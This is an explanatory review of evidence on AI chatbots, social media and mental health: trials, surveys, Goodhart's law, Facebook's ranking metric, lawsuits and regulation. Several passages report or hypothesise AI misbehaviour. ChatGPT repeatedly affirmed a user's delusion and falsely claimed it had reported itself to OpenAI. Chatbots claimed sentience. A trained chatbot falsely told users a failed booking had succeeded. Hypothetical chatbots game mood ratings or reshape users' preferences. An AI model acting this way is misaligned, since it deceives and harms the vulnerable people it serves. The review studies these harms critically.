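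Newer systems generate their replies with a language model. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports on Therabot, which 106 people with diagnosed depression, anxiety or eating disorders used on their phones. Among those with depression, symptoms of the condition fell by 51 per cent on average. That figure compares symptoms before and after using Therabot, so the benefit of Therabot itself is probably smaller.

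*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. The therapy group did best on depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With about 60 people per group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than half a standard deviation, and the benefit for depression pooled across trials is only a quarter of a standard deviation.

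The contrast with companions makes sense if the exercises produce the benefit. A therapy chatbot gives its users exercises to do between conversations, and these can help even if the users then stop using the chatbot. The boundary between therapy chatbots and companions isn't sharp, though. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students assigned a companion designed for wellness reported better wellbeing than students without one, and felt more connected to their university.

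### Do lonely people seek out chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

Most people given chatbots in trials had not sought one out. Surveys of existing users cover people who chose to use one, but researchers then have to work out whether the loneliness began before or after the chatbot use.

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Only about 12 per cent said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but about half described a character as a friend, companion or partner. People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing than other users in the researchers' main model. The gap was 0.22 in a model that accounted for how many close friends and relatives people had but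 left out how intensely they used the app. Much of the difference may therefore come from people's existing circumstances.

The gap was wider among people who disclosed more about themselves, which is surprising because confiding in another person usually goes with feeling better. But this pattern appeared only when the researchers relied on people's stated reason for using the app, not when they classified how people described their characters. People with more troubles also have more to disclose, and among the conversations in which users revealed most, 61 per cent concerned emotional distress and 18 per cent suicidal thoughts.

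Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) presents this research as showing that isolated people felt lonelier after seeking support from a chatbot. The study asked people about their wellbeing once, so it can't show a change. The press account also says that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with few friends. The coefficients in the paper point the other way:

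change in wellbeing per step of intensity = 0.25 − 0.11 × size of social network

Intense users were happier on average, and more clearly so if they had few people to talk to. The estimated association was 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.14 for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. This may not be cause and effect, since the measure of intensity counted things like using many characters and making them part of one's day, which contented enthusiasts may do. The association also disappeared when the researchers used people's chat histories.

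Following people over time is a better test. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted greater loneliness later. When they used a broader and steadier measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* quotes Folk and Dunn urging caution because their analyses were exploratory.

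*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Of the 439 who responded again, 108 had stopped using chatbots. How much people used the app at the first survey did not directly predict their wellbeing at the second. The researchers found only an indirect link, through time spent with others in person. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying these coefficients implies that a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route.

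That effect is small even if the researchers have the order of cause and effect right. They may have it wrong, because they measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing together in the second survey. The same pattern would appear if someone whose friends had moved away saw less of them, felt worse and talked to a chatbot more.

Other researchers sort users into types instead of looking for one average. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, divided 467 people who used chatbots socially into five groups, from those who treated the chatbot as an object to those who felt intimately bonded with it. The closer the bond, the more the chatbot met people's need to feel cared for, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. An earlier study they reviewed found seven types of companion user, including "Well-Adjusted Moderate", "Lonely Light" and "Fulfilled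 Dependent". These types are a reminder that heavy use isn't always a bad sign, but a survey can't show how someone came to be in a group.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) found that companion users' social media posts came to include more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, and to express more grief and more interest in other people. In 18 interviews, users described the comfort of feeling accepted and the chance to rehearse social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. Language is an unreliable measure of mood, however, and people who have got used to confiding in a chatbot may write more openly about feelings they already had.

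### Allan Brooks and the feedback loop

In their investigation of OpenAI for the *New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), published in the same newspaper, describes one of the best-documented cases. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT an ordinary question about pi. Over the next three weeks he talked with it for some 300 hours and came to believe that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He tried to warn the authorities. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. He finally described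 the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false, and he stopped believing in it.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the transcript. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report to OpenAI what had happened, it said it had, although it had no way to do so. The conversation took place after OpenAI had withdrawn its most sycophantic update, so the update can't explain ChatGPT's behaviour.

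Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a mechanism by which a chatbot could strengthen a user's beliefs. A user offers a tentative idea, and a chatbot inclined to agree develops it. The user takes this as confirmation and writes back with more conviction. The chatbot adapts to the conversation so far, so its next reply starts from the stronger version of the idea. People who are isolated, or whose illness already makes it hard to test their beliefs against reality, have less to interrupt the cycle.

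Simple arithmetic shows why asking again doesn't help. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his theory is right, and assumes that ChatGPT is twice as likely to endorse a true theory as a false one. Each endorsement should then double his odds, so seven would raise them from 1:99 to 128:99, or a 56 per cent chance. His reasoning is sound, but his assumption is wrong. If ChatGPT would have endorsed the theory whether or not it was true, the endorsements are not evidence for it, and he should still be at 1 per cent. A second opinion from a system that had not taken part in the conversation helped Brooks more than 50 from ChatGPT.

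In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many of whom came from a support group. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more likely to elicit them.

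### What doctors can infer without a comparison group

The study covers only chatbot conversations with 19 people in trouble, so it can't show how often chatbots say the same things to people who stay well. If chatbots also claim to be sentient in a fifth of their messages to contented users, the claim alone can't explain why others become ill.

A count of cases cannot show whether chatbots are causing more psychosis. If 25 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, then about 25,000 of 100 million chatbot users would have one each year, or about 480 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would talk to a chatbot about their delusions, just as earlier patients had delusions about radio and television. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania has the same problem, because it has no matching figure for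 people who don't use ChatGPT.

Individual cases can still be informative. A psychiatrist with the full transcript can see whether the false belief came before the chatbot or developed during the conversation, whether the chatbot added to it, and whether the patient recovered after stopping. In Brooks's case, the timing and the sudden recovery strongly suggest that ChatGPT played a part. But by the end he was also hardly sleeping, which can itself cause delusions. A doctor could reasonably conclude that the chatbot had contributed, but could not tell from his case whether this happens to one user in ten thousand or one in ten million.

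Claims that chatbots cause suicides and claims that they prevent them need the same caution. Kirk and colleagues note that the deaths of young users have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. De Freitas cites a study in which 3 per cent of Replika users said that the app had helped to prevent them from taking their own lives. Neither kind of evidence includes a comparison group. The survey also couldn't include users who had died, and those who answered can't know what would have happened without Replika. However, a transcript in which a chatbot encourages a person in crisis to harm themselves is enough to show that the product failed that person and should be fixed, even without an estimate of its effect on users overall.

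### Can people become addicted to a chatbot?

A late 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that neither addiction nor attachment to chatbots had been proved. Clinicians diagnosing an addiction look beyond heavy use to whether the person has lost control over it, carries on despite serious harm, and suffers when it stops.

Kirk and colleagues come closest to testing this in an experiment. Wanting something more while enjoying it less is typical of addiction, so they looked for people who, over the four weeks, liked the model less but became sadder when conversations ended. They found this pattern in 23 per cent of participants. Assigning people to a relationship-seeking model rather than a cold one produced one extra case for every 23 people, and adding emotional topics produced one for every 11.

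These people weren't necessarily addicted. Each person's liking and sadness could rise or fall, so some people were bound to end up in each of the four possible groups, including some whose answers had merely fluctuated. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model. Feeling a little sad that something is ending is very different from being unable to stop. Kirk and colleagues think the risk may be more accurately described as time lost from better activities than as addiction.

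De Freitas argues that people can become attached to AI companions, because users show all four signs that psychologists look for in close relationships: they keep the companion near, miss it when it is gone, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it. Replika users said they felt closer to the app than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than any other technology, but less than a pet. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. De Freitas accepts that the evidence is weakest for the claim that companions give people confidence elsewhere in life. The Replika surveys covered people who were still using the app, so they probably missed those who had tried it, felt nothing and deleted it.

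De Freitas adds that some companions act as though they need looking after, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone. If so, a user might stay out of duty, without craving or even enjoying the conversation. A questionnaire modelled on those for gambling or drug use could easily miss this kind of use.

There is a little evidence on what people do when a trial ends. UBC reports that after the Vancouver trial, students were more likely to keep texting a fellow student than to keep talking to Sam, though journal writers were the least likely to continue. That doesn't suggest Sam was unusually hard to give up. But researchers had assigned these students to a chatbot, and probably very few of them were the sort of person who would talk to one for 300 hours in three weeks.

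## What goes wrong when a wellbeing score becomes the target?

Every wellbeing score contains errors, and a system heavily optimised to raise the score may do so by increasing those errors instead of improving wellbeing. This matters because training a system to increase use can harm people, and the natural remedy is to train it to improve their wellbeing instead. For example, the makers of Critch and Russell's email helper could have rewarded it for how users said they felt.

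### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

The regressional form comes from ordinary measurement error. Picking the highest score selects for lucky errors as well as real improvements. A company might test 100 changes to its chatbot, each on 1,250 users, with 1,250 others as a control group. If the true effects on wellbeing are spread around zero with a typical size of about 0.02 SD, and chance errors are typically about 0.04 SD, the best-looking change will appear to improve wellbeing by about 0.11 SD. Its true effect will average only about 0.02 SD, which still leaves users slightly better off. Manheim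 and Garrabrant call this the simplest form and say it is unavoidable because every measure is inexact.

In the extremal form, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down at the extremes. Most people who report feeling cheerful, energetic and rested are doing well. But someone in a manic episode may report the same after three hours' sleep, so a system that pushed everyone towards the maximum score could count a serious illness as a success. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems, describes this form as especially worrying because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

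The causal form arises when someone changes the score without changing what it is meant to measure. If contented people tend to write more cheerful messages, a company might estimate mood from the words people use. A chatbot that prompted users to write down three good things every evening would raise that estimate even if nobody felt better.

In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. A clinic paid for each patient whose depression score improves could encourage patients to describe their worst days at the first appointment and their best at the last. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

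Optimising hard for a flawed measure can be useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is hugely wrong. If such errors are rare enough, a search for high scores mostly finds real improvements, but if they are common, the highest scores mostly come from errors, such as a high wellbeing score from a user who is manic. The risk therefore grows with the strength of the search, so a company that compares two versions of an app faces much less of it than one that trains a model on millions of ratings.

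### When the score leaves something out

Even an error-free score can do harm if it omits some of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several things and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. More of each thing is always better, but resources such as time and attention are limited, so the machine eventually has to provide less of one thing to provide more of another.

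They prove that, under two conditions, a machine that keeps optimising an incomplete goal will eventually leave the person worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large amount. First, every trade-off must stop being worthwhile if taken far enough, as usually happens when each extra unit of something is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the last. Second, at least one of the things left out of the goal must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage.

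An AI system can raise a wellbeing score by giving up things the score leaves out in exchange for more of what it measures. At first this may be good for the person, who may have had too little of what the score measures. But the system can keep raising the score as long as any of the other things remain, and nothing in its goal makes it stop when the trade-offs become bad for the person.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community wellbeing. The overall benefit is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows what happens from a starting point chosen for convenience, assuming that none of the four can fall below zero.

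| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Variety | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system's own score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. Including wellbeing in the goal doesn't solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four as the goal, and each time the total eventually fell below its starting level. If wellbeing were the only goal, the system in the table would end with 10 for wellbeing and 0 for everything else, for a total of 10.

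Wellbeing scores don't measure everything that makes a life go well, even if wellbeing itself includes all of it. The WHO-5 questionnaire, for example, has no question about friends or knowledge. In the 2018 deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook felt slightly better but knew less about the news. A system rewarded only for mood would not have counted that loss of knowledge against the result.

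The theorem describes what happens in the long run but not how soon things go wrong. It also assumes that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly revise the goal so that it always covers whatever would benefit them most at the time. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. Another solution is for the machine to keep everything outside the goal at its present level, but that is hard when nobody has a full list of what people value.

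### Raising the average without helping anyone

A company's average score can also rise because its unhappy users leave. If 80 of 100 users rate their mood 7 out of 10 and the other 20 rate it 3, the average is 6.2. If those 20 leave, the average rises to 7.0, although nobody is better off. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, because an A/B test that compared the moods of current users would favour whichever version drove more unhappy people away. To avoid this, the company would have to keep surveying everyone who started on each version, including those who had left, but people who have deleted an app seldom answer its surveys.

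A chatbot rewarded for users' mood ratings could raise them without improving users' lives. It could influence people's answers by asking about the best part of their day just before the survey, or by mentioning that most people choose 8. It could also lower their expectations. A man who has given up hope of a better job may sincerely report being more satisfied with the one he has.

An AI system optimised for a wellbeing score might make people feel better briefly but worse later. Someone with health anxiety may feel better for an evening after a chatbot says that a mole is harmless, but the worry returns and they ask again. If each reassurance raises that evening's rating by 2 points and lowers each of the next ten days' ratings by half a point, the person loses 3 points overall, but a survey at the end of each conversation would record only the 2-point gain.

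The chatbot might also discourage people from starting therapy or leaving a bad relationship. Either can make someone feel worse for weeks, so a chatbot rewarded for this week's mood would score higher by talking them out of it.

These are predictions based on the incentives, not observations of real products. They are plausible because a chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned similar tricks, such as telling users that a failed booking had succeeded. Following users for longer would expose the false reassurance but not the lowered expectations, because the man with the disappointing job would keep giving the same honest answer.

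### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a new measure, which it justified partly by users' wellbeing. In December 2017 two of its researchers had acknowledged in a company blog post (Ginsberg and Burke, *Hard Questions*, 2017) that passively consuming posts can harm people's mood, but said that interacting with others, especially close friends, can improve wellbeing (reported in Morris, *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health*, 2017). In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

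*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz, a CNN Business reporter who also saw internal documents, writes that the company quickly settled on the new measure that December.

Facebook called the measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned a post 1 point. Emoji reactions, replies to invitations and reshares without added text earned 5 points each, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Reactions including the angry emoji had already counted five times as much as a like since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five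 points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

Posts earned points for how much people interacted, whether or not the interaction did them any good. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any adjustments. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find readers.

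Facebook's own researchers reported that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because it produced comments and reshares. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change to Facebook's feed algorithm had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent or toxic material were unusually common among reshared posts. The change also had some benefits, as users found posts from people close to them more meaningful and the decline in comments slowed.

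In 2019 and 2020 Facebook staff proposed giving less weight to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts had reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but did not want to launch it if it significantly reduced MSI, according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team. By then MSI had become a goal in itself, although Facebook had introduced it to improve wellbeing.

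Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team working to limit this. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, accused the Wall Street Journal of attributing false motives to Facebook and quoting selectively (Clegg, *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, 2021). He argued that a company can reject a researcher's idea because of its drawbacks without ignoring the research.

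Clegg is right that one memo doesn't settle what a company knew, and Peretti and the political parties had their own reasons to blame the algorithm. But the claim in the memos was that the new points rewarded angry posts, and Stone was answering a much larger one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence on wellbeing itself. It cites an internal survey of 100,000 people in 2018, which compared users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. General wellbeing did not differ between the groups. The change therefore seems to have failed at its stated purpose, but there is no sign that it made the average user's wellbeing worse.

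Two forms of Goodhart's law help explain the failure. The causal form applies because increasing the number of comments doesn't necessarily make anyone happier, even if people who interact with close friends tend to be happier. The adversarial form applies because publishers then learned which posts earned the most points.

### Asking people and scoring quality

Companies can add other signals to a ranking. Cunningham and colleagues held a one-day workshop with 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute, and checked their conclusions against public evidence where they could. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people on a platform than a chronological feed does. They also found that companies can often keep still more people by giving weight to quality, a score for each post that is the same for every viewer.

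YouTube began to rank videos lower if a program classed them as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 per cent less. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook tried the reverse. For a random group of users, it removed some quality terms from the ranking, such as penalties for clickbait. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before launch, so a team judging by engagement could easily have rejected YouTube's change and approved Facebook's.

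Companies also ask people about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported that its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Because people nearly always give 4 or 5 out of 5, YouTube has offered options as strong as "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

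Using survey answers to rank posts can reduce some unwanted material. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to call them "worth your time", which cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. But former employees have said that Facebook chose another question, whether a post was "good for the world", because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to choose a question, but it means the answers are no longer independent evidence of what users want.

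None of this amounts to optimising wellbeing. People may return to a platform out of habit, and a post can be worth someone's time without improving their life. General wellbeing is also a poor signal for day-to-day ranking, because even large changes usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it much harder to improve how people felt in general.

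### Whose judgement counts?

Better surveys can't help if a system changes what a person wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it for fast food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat better. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. She isn't lying or misremembering when she gives the assistant the top rating, so a better questionnaire wouldn't reveal a problem.

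In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original values, and each later one is worth +100 by his new values. If a system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is positive by the third exposure, so the system makes him a conspiracy theorist. Judging everything by a person's original wishes can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed only his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

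Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement a system should serve.

| Whose judgement counts | Argument for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if they approve of it afterwards |
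| The person at the start | The system seems to have no reason to change them | It may trap them in old views, or make them miserable for an old ambition |
| The people they would have become without the system | They can still grow naturally | It can't help them grow beyond that, and may still push them in bad directions |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | The system can't influence what they want | It may be able to do almost nothing |
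| The person now, counting only the next response | The system has no reason to plan ahead | It may still serve clickbait, and is less capable |
| One chosen version, such as a better-informed self | That version may judge best | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| Every version they could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | No version is worse off by its own standards | Often only doing nothing passes |

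Recommenders trained on long-term engagement roughly follow the first of these rules, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, which is closer to the second rule, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

A depressed patient is a hard case for several of the rules. At the start he may believe that he is worthless and that nothing will help, and want a chatbot to agree. Most people would give more weight to his judgement after he recovers, although in Bob's case they would trust the earlier judgement. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe either a harmful change or a welcome one. A company therefore can't find the right rule by analysing its users' scores, because the scores don't show whether a change is a recovery or the result of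 manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable assistants may be possible, since people help each other without a theory of changing selves. A therapist may influence a patient's outlook if the patient came for that purpose and can question the therapist or leave. A company could ask for similar consent before a chatbot tries to change someone's outlook, although the person consenting can't know exactly how they will change.

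### Using a score as an alarm

A wellbeing score that fails as a target can still help detect harm. A company could keep the score out of training and staff bonuses, and compare it between randomly assigned users of the old and new versions before a release. If the score were lower with the new version, staff would investigate. A higher score would not count in the new version's favour, so staff would have no reason to inflate it, and training would not push the system to do so.

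A wellbeing score used only as a safety check can become a target again if staff can keep submitting new versions until one passes. Suppose the check catches a harmful version of an AI system 80 per cent of the time. If a team submits ten slightly different harmful versions, and the results are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will pass. To reduce this risk, the company would have to limit repeat attempts, or retest the final version on new users with a measure the team had not seen.

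A warning system based on surveys also has to measure the right harm. Facebook's 2018 survey found no change in general wellbeing, so a warning system based on it would have missed publishers filling the feed with angrier posts. Narrower questions can detect more. Facebook and Instagram also regularly surveyed people about whether they had experienced specific problems, such as bullying or inflammatory posts, in the past seven days. In 2020 Instagram used survey answers to compare users who had its recent changes with users who did not. Bullying was equally common in both groups, but those with the changes reported that it was less severe.

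## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Courts, governments and AI companies have tried to reduce the harm, mostly since 2024. Most of their measures are too new for anyone to know how they affect mental health. Researchers know most about Australia's minimum age for social media accounts, which had kept few children off the platforms after three months.

### Suing over design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent towards a 20-year-old woman named Kaley. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and later developed depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), no jury had previously treated social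 media apps as defective products.

Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. They argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters made the apps a "digital casino". In April the highest court in Massachusetts accepted a similar distinction, ruling that Section 230 does not automatically block claims about how a company designs its product (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026)).

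The Los Angeles verdict isn't final. A judge rejected the companies' request to overturn it (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026)).

A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers who blamed the apps for their mental health problems and disordered eating, ended in settlements before a verdict. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other, an 18-year-old from Mississippi known as K.D.B., on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026)). Snap, which owns Snapchat, was the last defendant and settled three days after Meta's second settlement (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Thousands of similar lawsuits are still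 pending.

### Why a verdict doesn't settle the science

Kaley's jury had to decide whether her compulsive use of social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a cause. Because several things can be substantial factors at once, the jurors could accept this evidence and still find that the apps had contributed. Nobody asked them whether social media harms teenagers in general, or by how much.

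It is also hard to judge a single case from evidence about averages. Teague and colleagues' correlation implies that 11.6 per cent of heavier users and 8.4 per cent of lighter users are depressed. Even if use caused the whole gap, 84 of every 116 depressed heavier users would have been depressed anyway. The chance that heavier use caused any one person's depression would therefore be about 28 per cent, well below the civil standard of "more likely than not". A claimant relying on statistics alone could meet that standard only if heavier use at least doubled the risk.

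A jury can do better than this by studying one person's history, much as a psychiatrist can with a full transcript. But it can't know how Kaley would have fared in the same home without Instagram. The verdict in her case could be correct even if the average effect on teenagers were zero.

Settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial whether or not it thinks it caused harm. Other cases don't depend on mental health. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about safety and failed to protect children from predators. A claim that a company misled people depends largely on what it said and knew.

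Trials do make useful documents public. Kaley's lawyers showed the jury a Meta memo reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13.

### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial in California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). When the states announced the deal, it still needed a court's approval. Some of the terms depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar ones.

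| Term | What Meta accepted | If its rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour |
| Night block for under-18s | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the time limits | 5 years | 10 years |
| Payment to the states | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

Under Meta's settlement, only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes in a day (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc*, 2026). It has to hide like counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, silence notifications at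 night and during school hours, and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised.

Many critics mention endless scrolling first, but Meta's settlement leaves it alone, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out (Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The personalised feed also remains the default, and the settlement does not require Meta to adopt the alternative rankings that researchers have tested.

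Some of the terms address problems that the experiments revealed. Young adults told to keep to an hour a day mostly ignored the limit, but these teenagers can't. A limit on everyone under 18 also applies to a teenager's friends, so a teenager who cuts down should miss less socially than one who cuts down alone. But the adults who left Instagram in 2020 spent all the time they saved on other apps. A teenager who reaches Meta's limit can open TikTok, which is a good reason for the terms that depend on rivals. Meta (2026) says its protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them, though it also has a commercial interest in their doing so.

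Meta has four to six months to introduce most of these changes and a year for its new age checks, so there are no results yet. An independent auditor will have access to the company's raw data, but the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Scientific American mentions plans for a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online. Researchers will find it hard to tell which change made a difference, because so many will be introduced together.

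### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law allows fines for companies but not for children or parents. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following families for two years with help from Stanford University. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares families' answers from just before the law took effect with answers from March and April 2026.

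| Children aged 10 to 15, or their parents | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say those without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65 per cent thought the law had not affected them. But the share using social media fell by only 4.4 percentage points, so these results don't show that staying off it is useless. Even if every child who stopped had gained 0.22 standard deviations, the larger of the estimates from adults, the average would have risen by only about 0.01, which is too little for a survey of around 1,000 parents and children to detect.

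Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, which was the main reason given. Another 18 per cent said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. Over a third had listed their age as 16 or more.

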